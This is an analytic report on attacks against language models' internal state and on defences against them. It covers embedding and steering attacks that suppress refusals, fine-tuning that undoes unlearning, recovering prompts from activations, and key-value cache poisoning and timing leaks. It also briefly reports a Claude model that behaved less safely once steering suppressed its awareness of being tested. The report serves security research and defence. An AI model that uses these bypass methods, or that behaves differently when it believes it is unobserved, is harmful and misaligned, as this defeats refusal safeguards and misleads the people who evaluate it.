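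vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, had an ordinary software flaw in its feature for accepting embedding vectors, catalogued as CVE-2025-62164. Customers could submit vectors in a compact format that lists only the non-zero numbers and their positions, which vLLM then expanded into a full array. It did not check the positions first, because PyTorch, the library it relied on, had stopped checking them by default. If the array had room for 4,000 numbers and the list gave a position of 5 million, the server could write to memory outside the array. An attacker could use this to crash the server and possibly to run code on it.

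vLLM's developers fixed the flaw and disabled embedding input by default, so that operators now have to turn it on deliberately. Related flaws followed in 2026. Such flaws are serious because an attacker who can run code on the server may be able to reach the weights and other customers' requests. But they are also familiar, and developers can fix them by validating the input, as they would for any program that opens files from strangers.

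An embedding attack on refusal doesn't need a software flaw. The submitted vectors can be valid input that the server processes as its developers intended, and still make the model answer a harmful request, so the fix for CVE-2025-62164 doesn't prevent the attack. It does less direct damage than exploiting that flaw, since the vectors affect only the attacker's own answers, but it is harder to prevent because no simple rule separates harmful vectors from harmless ones. A filter that reads prompts doesn't help either, because the prompt contains no text. An operator who needs to accept embeddings would have to check the answers or monitor the activations, and the vLLM documentation's advice to offer the feature only to trusted users is sensible.

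### Tampering as a test for models that accept only text

Developers can also use internal attacks to test models whose users will only send text. They usually test a model by searching for prompts that make it misbehave, but this can show only that the model is at least as bad as the worst answer found. They can't try every prompt, because there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Che and colleagues propose that developers also tamper with the model's weights and activations, much as engineers test structures under heavier loads than they expect in use.

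To find out whether such tests are informative, they used eight methods to make Llama-3 8B unlearn hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method's training run and added one model another group had published, for 65 models in total. They tried to recover the knowledge with five text attacks and six kinds of tampering: perturbing the input embeddings, perturbing the activations, removing some of the weights, fine-tuning on harmless text, and two forms of fine-tuning on biology papers. Each attack had to work across all questions, so it could not succeed by forcing one answer.

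The table shows how accurately the original model and the best version from five of the methods answer WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions where guessing would score 25%. The last column gives each version's score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, before any attack.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
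| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Tampering recovered much more accuracy than text attacks from every unlearning method except TAR, and the TAR model could barely hold a conversation. Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering and could undo even the best unlearning within 16 steps. Some of the recovered accuracy may come from new learning, because the fine-tuning used biology papers, but so few steps leave little time to teach a model a subject from scratch.

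To choose the best version from each run, and to weight the models when comparing attacks, Che and colleagues used a score that rewards forgetting hazardous biology and penalises lost general ability:

$$\text{score} = \frac{(\text{hazard}_{\text{before}} - \text{hazard}_{\text{after}}) - (\text{utility}_{\text{before}} - \text{utility}_{\text{after}})}{\text{hazard}_{\text{before}} - \text{hazard}_{\text{guessing}}}$$

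Utility is a weighted average of three tests, with MT-Bench counting for half. Rerouting cut WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and lowered utility by only 0.01, so its score is $(0.44 - 0.01)/0.45 \approx 0.96$, the highest of the eight. TAR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy almost as much but scored 0.09 because it also greatly reduced general ability.

With models weighted this way, how well fine-tuning, embedding and activation attacks worked on a model correlated with how well the best text attack did. Three components accounted for 89% of the variation in the success of the 11 attacks. A model that resisted one attack therefore tended to resist similar ones, and a developer could learn something about a model's resistance to unknown text attacks by testing it against a few attacks of other kinds.

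The correlation is less informative than it may sound because the 65 models are far from independent. All of them came from the same original, and most were successive versions from the same eight training runs. Among the best versions from the eight methods, the gains from the best text attack and the best tampering attack have a correlation of only about 0.4, though eight models are too few for a reliable estimate. The gap can be large for a single model, as with rerouting, where text attacks recovered 2 percentage points and tampering recovered 40.

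Tampering is thus more useful for ruling danger out than for predicting it. If extensive fine-tuning can't make a model show a dangerous ability, a text prompt probably can't either. If fine-tuning succeeds, as it did with every unlearned model that still worked well, the developer learns that the knowledge is still there but not whether a user could reach it with a prompt, partly because tampering can put a model into internal states that no prompt produces. The first row of the table also suggests that tampering isn't a strict upper limit on text attacks, since the best text attack did slightly better on the original model.

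For circuit breakers, an internal attack did give an early warning, since Schwinn and Geisler's embedding attack broke them a year before Nasr and colleagues broke them with text. But the embedding attack worked just as well on models without circuit breakers, so a developer could not have used it to predict which models would be easiest to break with text.

For open-weight models, tampering tests need no such extrapolation, because attackers can do exactly what the testers do. TamperBench found at least one successful attack against each of its 21 models, which is direct evidence about the risk of releasing them. Che and colleagues point out that developers have not always run such tests. Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't mention tampering, although Meta was about to release the weights of both.

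## Whether access to internals is a separate security boundary

Providers of hosted models already guard their weights, but this doesn't fully control who can read or change the model's activations, so internal access needs its own protection. A provider can let customers steer a model without giving them its weights, and an intruder who can't copy the weights may still be able to alter a run.

A security boundary is a line where a person's rights change, so the system must check anyone who crosses it. An operating system, for example, lets a program use its own memory freely but checks any attempt to read another program's. A boundary around a model's internal state would be worth having if crossing it gave someone a power they didn't already have, and if the system could check them there. The power they gain depends on whether they read or write the internal state, and on whether the run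 is their own or someone else's.

| | In their own run | In someone else's run |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Material for building steering vectors or copying parts of the model | The other person's prompt |
| Writing | Answers the model would otherwise refuse to give | Control over answers the other person relies on |

### What reading reveals

Anyone who can read the activations from another person's prompt can often reconstruct it. Mishra and colleagues build on a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that two different prompts almost never produce the same activations in a transformer, so an activation in principle identifies the text that produced it. Nikolaou and colleagues also provide an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the text. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, keeps that token and moves on to the next position. For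 a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this takes at most 12.8 million trials, while testing every 100-token prompt would take $128{,}000^{100}$. The attacker needs a working copy of the model and the activation at every position.

Other methods work from less convenient data. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used only the last layer's activations from GPT-2, a small early model. Their method adjusts free input vectors by gradient descent until the vectors reproduce the leaked activations, and only then chooses real tokens. With 10-token prompts, it recovered the exact text 66.9% of the time, and 97.5% when they considered more candidate tokens. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens, with tests on medical dialogues and programming questions. Adding noise to the activations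 was a poor defence, because the attack still recovered text with a similar meaning when the noise seriously damaged the model's answers.

A model's output alone reveals much less about the prompt than its activations do. According to *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), no earlier method could reliably reconstruct a prompt from a model's output, even for small models. Read access to the activations from someone else's run therefore gives an attacker additional power, and providers should protect stored or transmitted activations as carefully as the prompts themselves. This matters most when several organisations each run some of a model's layers, because each one receives the hidden states of every user's prompt.

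Letting users read the activations from their own runs is less of a privacy problem, since they know what they typed. But they may not know the application's confidential system prompt, and could presumably recover it the same way. They could also learn about the model. *From Models to Services*, a review of security research on hosted models (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that recovered one layer of OpenAI production models for less than $20. The attack used only token probabilities, which the interface returned at the time. Providers have since restricted that feature. Activations would give someone trying to steal a model much more information than token probabilities do.

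### What writing adds

Different prompts lead to different activations, but most possible activations don't correspond to any prompt. Mishra and colleagues use this to prove that steering puts a model in states that no prompt produces.

Let $F$ be the function that computes the activation at a chosen layer from the activations at earlier positions, the current token $s_i$ and the weights $\Theta$. Steering adds a vector $v$ at every position:

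$$\tilde{r}_i = F(\tilde{r}_{<i},\, s_i;\, \Theta) + v$$

Let $r'_k$ be the activation at position $k$ of a different prompt, without steering. If $v$ is a difference in means over at least two prompts of each kind, then

$$P_\Theta\big(\tilde{r}_i = r'_k\big) = 0$$

where the probability is over the random initial weights. A model's context limit allows only finitely many prompts, so the probability that any of them gives a match is also zero.

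The proof considers the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the weights:

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert \tilde{r}_i - r'_k \rVert^2$$

This function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near any point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, which a random draw has zero probability of hitting. For example, $x^2 - 1$ is zero at only two points. Mishra and colleagues therefore only have to construct one setting of the weights for which the activations differ to rule out the first case. They use the same argument to show that if an attacker picks a vector that forces a match at one token, the activations differ again at the next.

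The theorem assumes that the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and that training consists of finitely many gradient steps. It also requires the feed-forward layers to use a real-analytic activation function such as GELU or tanh. ReLU doesn't qualify because it has a corner at zero. Finally, the theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, while computers round them.

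Rounding weakens the argument. Llama-3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so at 16 bits each there are at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible vectors. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more 3,900-token prompts than possible vectors, so some of those prompts must produce the same vector at their last token. Counting alone therefore no longer rules out a prompt reaching a particular steered state, though it doesn't show that one can. In an experiment with a model rounded to 4 bits, Mishra and colleagues still found no matches.

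More importantly, the theorem doesn't account for how far steering moves the activation. It applies equally to a steering vector a billion times shorter than the activation, which would hardly change the model's answers. The theorem therefore proves that write access can create new internal states, but only experiments can show whether those states lead to behaviour that a prompt couldn't produce.

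Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on activations from three models with up to about a billion parameters. It recovered the prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they took the closest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as it would without steering. They also put up to 64 examples of harmful requests and answers before a new request. With enough examples, the model complied more often, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. Text and steering can thus produce similar behaviour through different internal states.

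The behavioural difference is clearest in a model hardened against text-based attacks. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple attack that makes the model begin its reply with the word "Here" by counting refusal phrases in replies to 572 harmful requests.

| Model | No attack | Forced opening | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
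| Llama-3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

For the ordinary Llama models, write access added little to what the forced opening already achieved. For the hardened model, nearly all of the attack's success came from write access, though a better text attack would probably have got some answers. So even if a model resists text attacks, a provider can't assume it is safe to let customers steer it.

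### The cache as a boundary of its own

The key-value cache is easier to treat as a separate security boundary than activations in general, because it persists between steps and some servers share it between customers. Hossain and colleagues, who damaged answers by corrupting stored keys, argue that developers should treat the cache's integrity as its own boundary. They have in mind compromised serving software and badly configured shared servers. Input filters check the prompt before the model builds the cache, and tampering with the cache afterwards leaves the prompt and the weights unchanged, so neither input filters nor weight checks would detect it.

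In those cases the attacker has already got past some other protection. The argument for a separate boundary is stronger when the attacker is an ordinary customer. In the attack by Zhu and colleagues, a user who can only chat, and can't read, edit or delete stored entries, gets the system to save a misleading cache entry that other people's requests later load. The attacker has permission to chat, and the server has permission to save and load entries, so checking permissions wouldn't reveal anything wrong. The system lacks a check on whether state computed from one customer's text should influence another customer's answer.

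Shared caches also leak information to people without read access. If a request begins with text that is already in the cache, the server answers faster. An attacker can therefore test a guess about the beginning of another customer's prompt by sending it and measuring the delay. Zhou and colleagues describe PromptPeek, an attack that exploits shared caches to reconstruct other users' prompts token by token. They also cite a late 2024 audit of 17 commercial providers that detected prompt caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache between users.

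A server can check permissions whenever it saves or loads a cache entry, but a single run has no equally natural checkpoint because one layer's activations pass straight to the next.

### Where possession of the weights settles the matter

A security boundary around a model's activations would not restrict someone who runs a downloaded copy, because they can already read and change any of its internals. Nor would it restrict an employee who can copy a hosted model's weights. Providers often give staff access to activations and weights together. RAND (2024) notes in its framework for protecting model weights that popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives users full access to the weights. A researcher who only needs to read activations may therefore get the weights too.

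This argument only covers what people do with their own copy. If they load a poisoned steering vector or a backdoored autoencoder, the supplier gains influence over their runs without access to their computer, even though they hold the weights. This changes what the supplier can do, so the natural place for a check is where the program loads the file.

Several groups can have some access to a hosted model's internals without having its weights. Customers of a steering service such as Ember can change activations within limits. Customers who share a server can affect one another through the cache. External evaluators may need to inspect or steer a model that its developer would never let them copy. Guarding the weights doesn't determine what these groups can do with the activations.

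### Does accepting vectors add a new risk?

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce, which builds products on language models, argue in *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization* that providers should let customers send vectors as well as text. In their experiment, Llama-3 8B sorted film reviews into five grades. Text prompts stopped improving after a modest amount of labelled data, while a prompt made of learned vectors kept improving. A customer could therefore use vectors to adapt a model to a task without fine-tuning it or writing ever longer instructions.

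Yang and colleagues also argue that accepting vectors adds no fundamentally new attack surface, though they say this isn't a formal proof. They assume that attackers can send queries and see the answers, but can't see the weights, activations or gradients, and that the provider limits the number of queries and monitors use. Under these assumptions, an attacker learns only what appears in the output, whether the input was text or vectors. Vectors might make a behaviour quicker to find, but they don't increase the amount of information that the output can carry.

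The argument is reasonable for the leakage of stored information, and an experiment by Schwinn and colleagues partly supports it. Their embedding attack recovered only slightly more of a model's supposedly unlearned knowledge than sampling 100 answers per question did, so access to the embeddings mostly made the search faster. That speed would still matter to a provider that limits queries, because a customer who asks every question 100 times is much easier to notice.

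Yang and colleagues' argument doesn't work for refusals. The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so any prompt could in principle produce any text, including a harmful answer. By their standard, an ordinary jailbreak would add no new risk either, because it too only makes an output that was already possible more likely. Refusal training protects people by making harmful answers rare and hard to obtain, so providers should worry about a faster way to find them.

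The assumption that attackers lack gradients also fails when a service hosts an open-weight model, because customers can optimise vectors on a private copy. They would then need only a few queries to the service, so query limits would hardly matter. The assumption is more realistic for a closed model, where attackers would have to search using only the model's answers. Yang and colleagues note that such methods generally work less well than gradient-based ones, but they expect these methods to improve, and their proposal depends on customers being able to use them. A method that can teach a model to grade film reviews from its answers alone could presumably also be used to search for vectors that weaken refusal.

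The remaining assumption is monitoring, which for vector input has to check answers or activations instead of prompts. With those checks and a closed model, vector input may be an acceptable risk for customers the provider knows, but the evidence doesn't support offering it to everyone on the same terms as text.

### How much access evaluators need

External evaluators have good reasons to ask for internal access. Mishra and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a Claude model gave almost no unsafe answers in standard safety tests, but gave more when researchers used steering to suppress its awareness of being tested. In one trial, 8% of its behaviour was misaligned. An evaluator who could only send text would have struggled to find this.

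Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give evaluators "appropriate" access, a term the code does not define precisely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | Main kinds of model access |
|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, the chain of thought, versions without safety training, and the option to switch off filters |
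| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities and control over how the model picks tokens |
| AL3 | Also reading and changing activations, gradients, and fine-tuning towards any chosen objective |

Their general classification puts reading activations in a middle "grey-box" category and full read and write access in the "white-box" category. But the detailed list for AL2 omits activations, so an evaluator who only wants to read them would seem to need AL3.

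Charnock and colleagues rank access to activations and gradients above AL2 because it could help someone reverse-engineer the model, perhaps even its weights. But AL2 already allows fine-tuning, which can remove refusals at least as thoroughly as steering does. The order is therefore a reasonable guide to the danger to the company's secrets, but a poor one to the danger of misuse.

Charnock and colleagues propose several safeguards. The evaluator can work on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Accounts can expire automatically and give access only to what the evaluation requires. Audit trails can record who connected and what they did, and confidentiality agreements can discourage leaks. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, could eventually allow deeper access without exposing the model, but the researchers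 think such tools need to become more efficient first. They regard AL2 as achievable now. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access to a closed model.

### What existing frameworks cover

RAND's framework is the most detailed public guide to protecting weights. It sets out five security levels, from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states, and lists measures for each. It covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, and deliberately excludes model integrity and the misuse of legitimate interfaces, though RAND says both are important.

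Because of this scope, an interface can satisfy the framework and still allow attacks on activations. At the third level, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, RAND says authorised users should reach the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy. One acceptable design gives trusted researchers two functions. The first takes embedding vectors and returns the results of the final layer, and the second returns gradients with respect to the input. If built carefully, this interface reveals little about the weights, but it provides almost everything an embedding attack requires.

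Another design lets researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, as long as little data comes out. RAND's example is a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is roughly a third of one percent of a one-terabyte model. The limit would also slow the export of activations. If each activation had 16,384 coordinates at 16 bits each, a researcher could take out about 12 an hour. But the limit wouldn't stop steering, because the researcher could compute a refusal direction and delete it on the server. A harmful answer of a few kilobytes would then fit within the limit.

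Some of RAND's measures would help. It recommends that two people approve sensitive code changes, and that no interface to a sufficiently capable model bypass monitoring. It also recommends regularly comparing software with a trusted copy, and notes that developers could extend this to protect the integrity of the whole system. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is also about preventing disclosure. It applies the same approach to the methods behind AI systems, with 44 ways to steal them and five security levels.

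The review by Zhou and colleagues covers hosted services more broadly. It includes 120 studies and draws five trust boundaries between parties that don't trust one another. None of these boundaries surrounds the activations, but attacks on internal state cross most of them. The examples in the last column are not from the review.

| Boundary | What it separates | Example involving internal state |
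|---|---|---|
| Client and interface | Customers from the provider's interface | An embedding attack |
| Between tenants | Customers who share a server | A poisoned shared cache |
| Within the context | Developer instructions, user input and outside content | None |
| Customer and provider | Customers from the company running the model | A provider reading prompts from stored activations |
| Supply chain | The provider from its suppliers | A backdoored autoencoder |

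This suggests that defending against most attacks doesn't require a single new security boundary around the activations. Providers could instead treat reading and writing internal state as separate permissions and check them at existing boundaries. Some of those boundaries need a wider definition. For example, Zhou and colleagues describe the boundary between tenants mainly in terms of timing, but cache poisoning lets one tenant change another's answers.

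The review's scheme treats the provider as a single party, so none of its five boundaries covers an employee or evaluator who is allowed to run a model but not to copy it or remove its refusals. Internal access needs a separate boundary in this case, because RAND's controls protect the weights from such a person but leave the activations largely unprotected.

### Practical controls

| Control | What it would help stop | What it would miss |
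|---|---|---|
| Separate permissions for reading and writing | An evaluator with read access steering the model, or a steering customer collecting activations | Attacks that need only the permission the person has |
| Limits on added vectors | Very strong steering and long searches | Moderate vectors that weaken refusal |
| Logs of internal access | Repeated misuse, if someone reviews them | The first successful attempt |
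| A separate cache for each customer | Poisoning and timing attacks between customers | An intruder on the server |
| Attested hardware | Reading or tampering from outside the protected program | Misuse of functions the program offers |

Separate read and write permissions would make attacks harder but not prevent them. Computing a refusal direction from contrasting prompts requires read access, so a customer with only write access loses the easiest way to build a good vector. However, Korznikov and colleagues needed only write access and the model's answers to try random vectors and average the ones that worked. A provider would also have to limit how many vectors a customer can try.

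A provider can easily limit a vector's length, but a safe limit is hard to choose. Random vectors weakened refusal at strengths that barely affected a model's general ability, so any limit high enough for useful steering might also allow some harmful answers. Restricting customers to a fixed set of vectors that the provider has tested would be safer but less flexible. In either case, the provider would still need to check the model's answers.

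A log should record who added which vector, at which layer and how strongly. It shouldn't keep the resulting activations unless there is a reason to, because anyone who obtained them might be able to reconstruct users' prompts. A provider that does keep them needs to protect the log as it would private conversations.

Giving each customer a separate cache works well but loses the efficiency of sharing. Zhou and colleagues describe a compromise, SafeKV, that shares only the entries it classifies as non-sensitive. It stopped more than 94% of timing attacks and handled up to 2.66 times as many requests as a system with a separate cache for each user. But it would probably do little against HijackKV, which poisons passages such as a company's list of common questions, because these contain nothing private and SafeKV would presumably share them. KV-Cloak scrambles stored entries so that someone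 who steals them can't recover the text, but detecting changes to entries requires something like the checksums that Yamamoto and Matsuura tested. Checksums wouldn't stop HijackKV either, since the server itself computes the poisoned entries and would give them valid checksums.

Attested hardware protects a program's memory from the rest of the machine and issues a signed statement of which program is running. A customer can verify the statement before sending a prompt, and a developer can verify it before sending weights to someone else's data centre. Zhou and colleagues report that the protected mode on NVIDIA's Hopper processors slows most language model queries by less than 7%. This protection would help against an operator or intruder who tries to read activations or overwrite the cache from outside the program. But if the approved program has a steering function, the hardware will protect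 a malicious customer's use of it just as it protects anyone else's. Customers can use the protection only if the provider offers it.

A related technique, TOPLOC, makes the server commit to compact fingerprints of its activations, which a verifier can use to detect changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. In principle, it could also reveal a steering vector added by an intruder, since the activations would differ from those of a run without it. The verifier couldn't distinguish a harmful vector from a permitted one without knowing which vectors the provider had approved.

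Combining these controls may also leave gaps. Zhou and colleagues found no study testing whether attested hardware keeps customers' data private when customers share a cache inside the protected program. The hardware would treat them all as part of the same trusted computation, so the server software would still have to keep their data separate.
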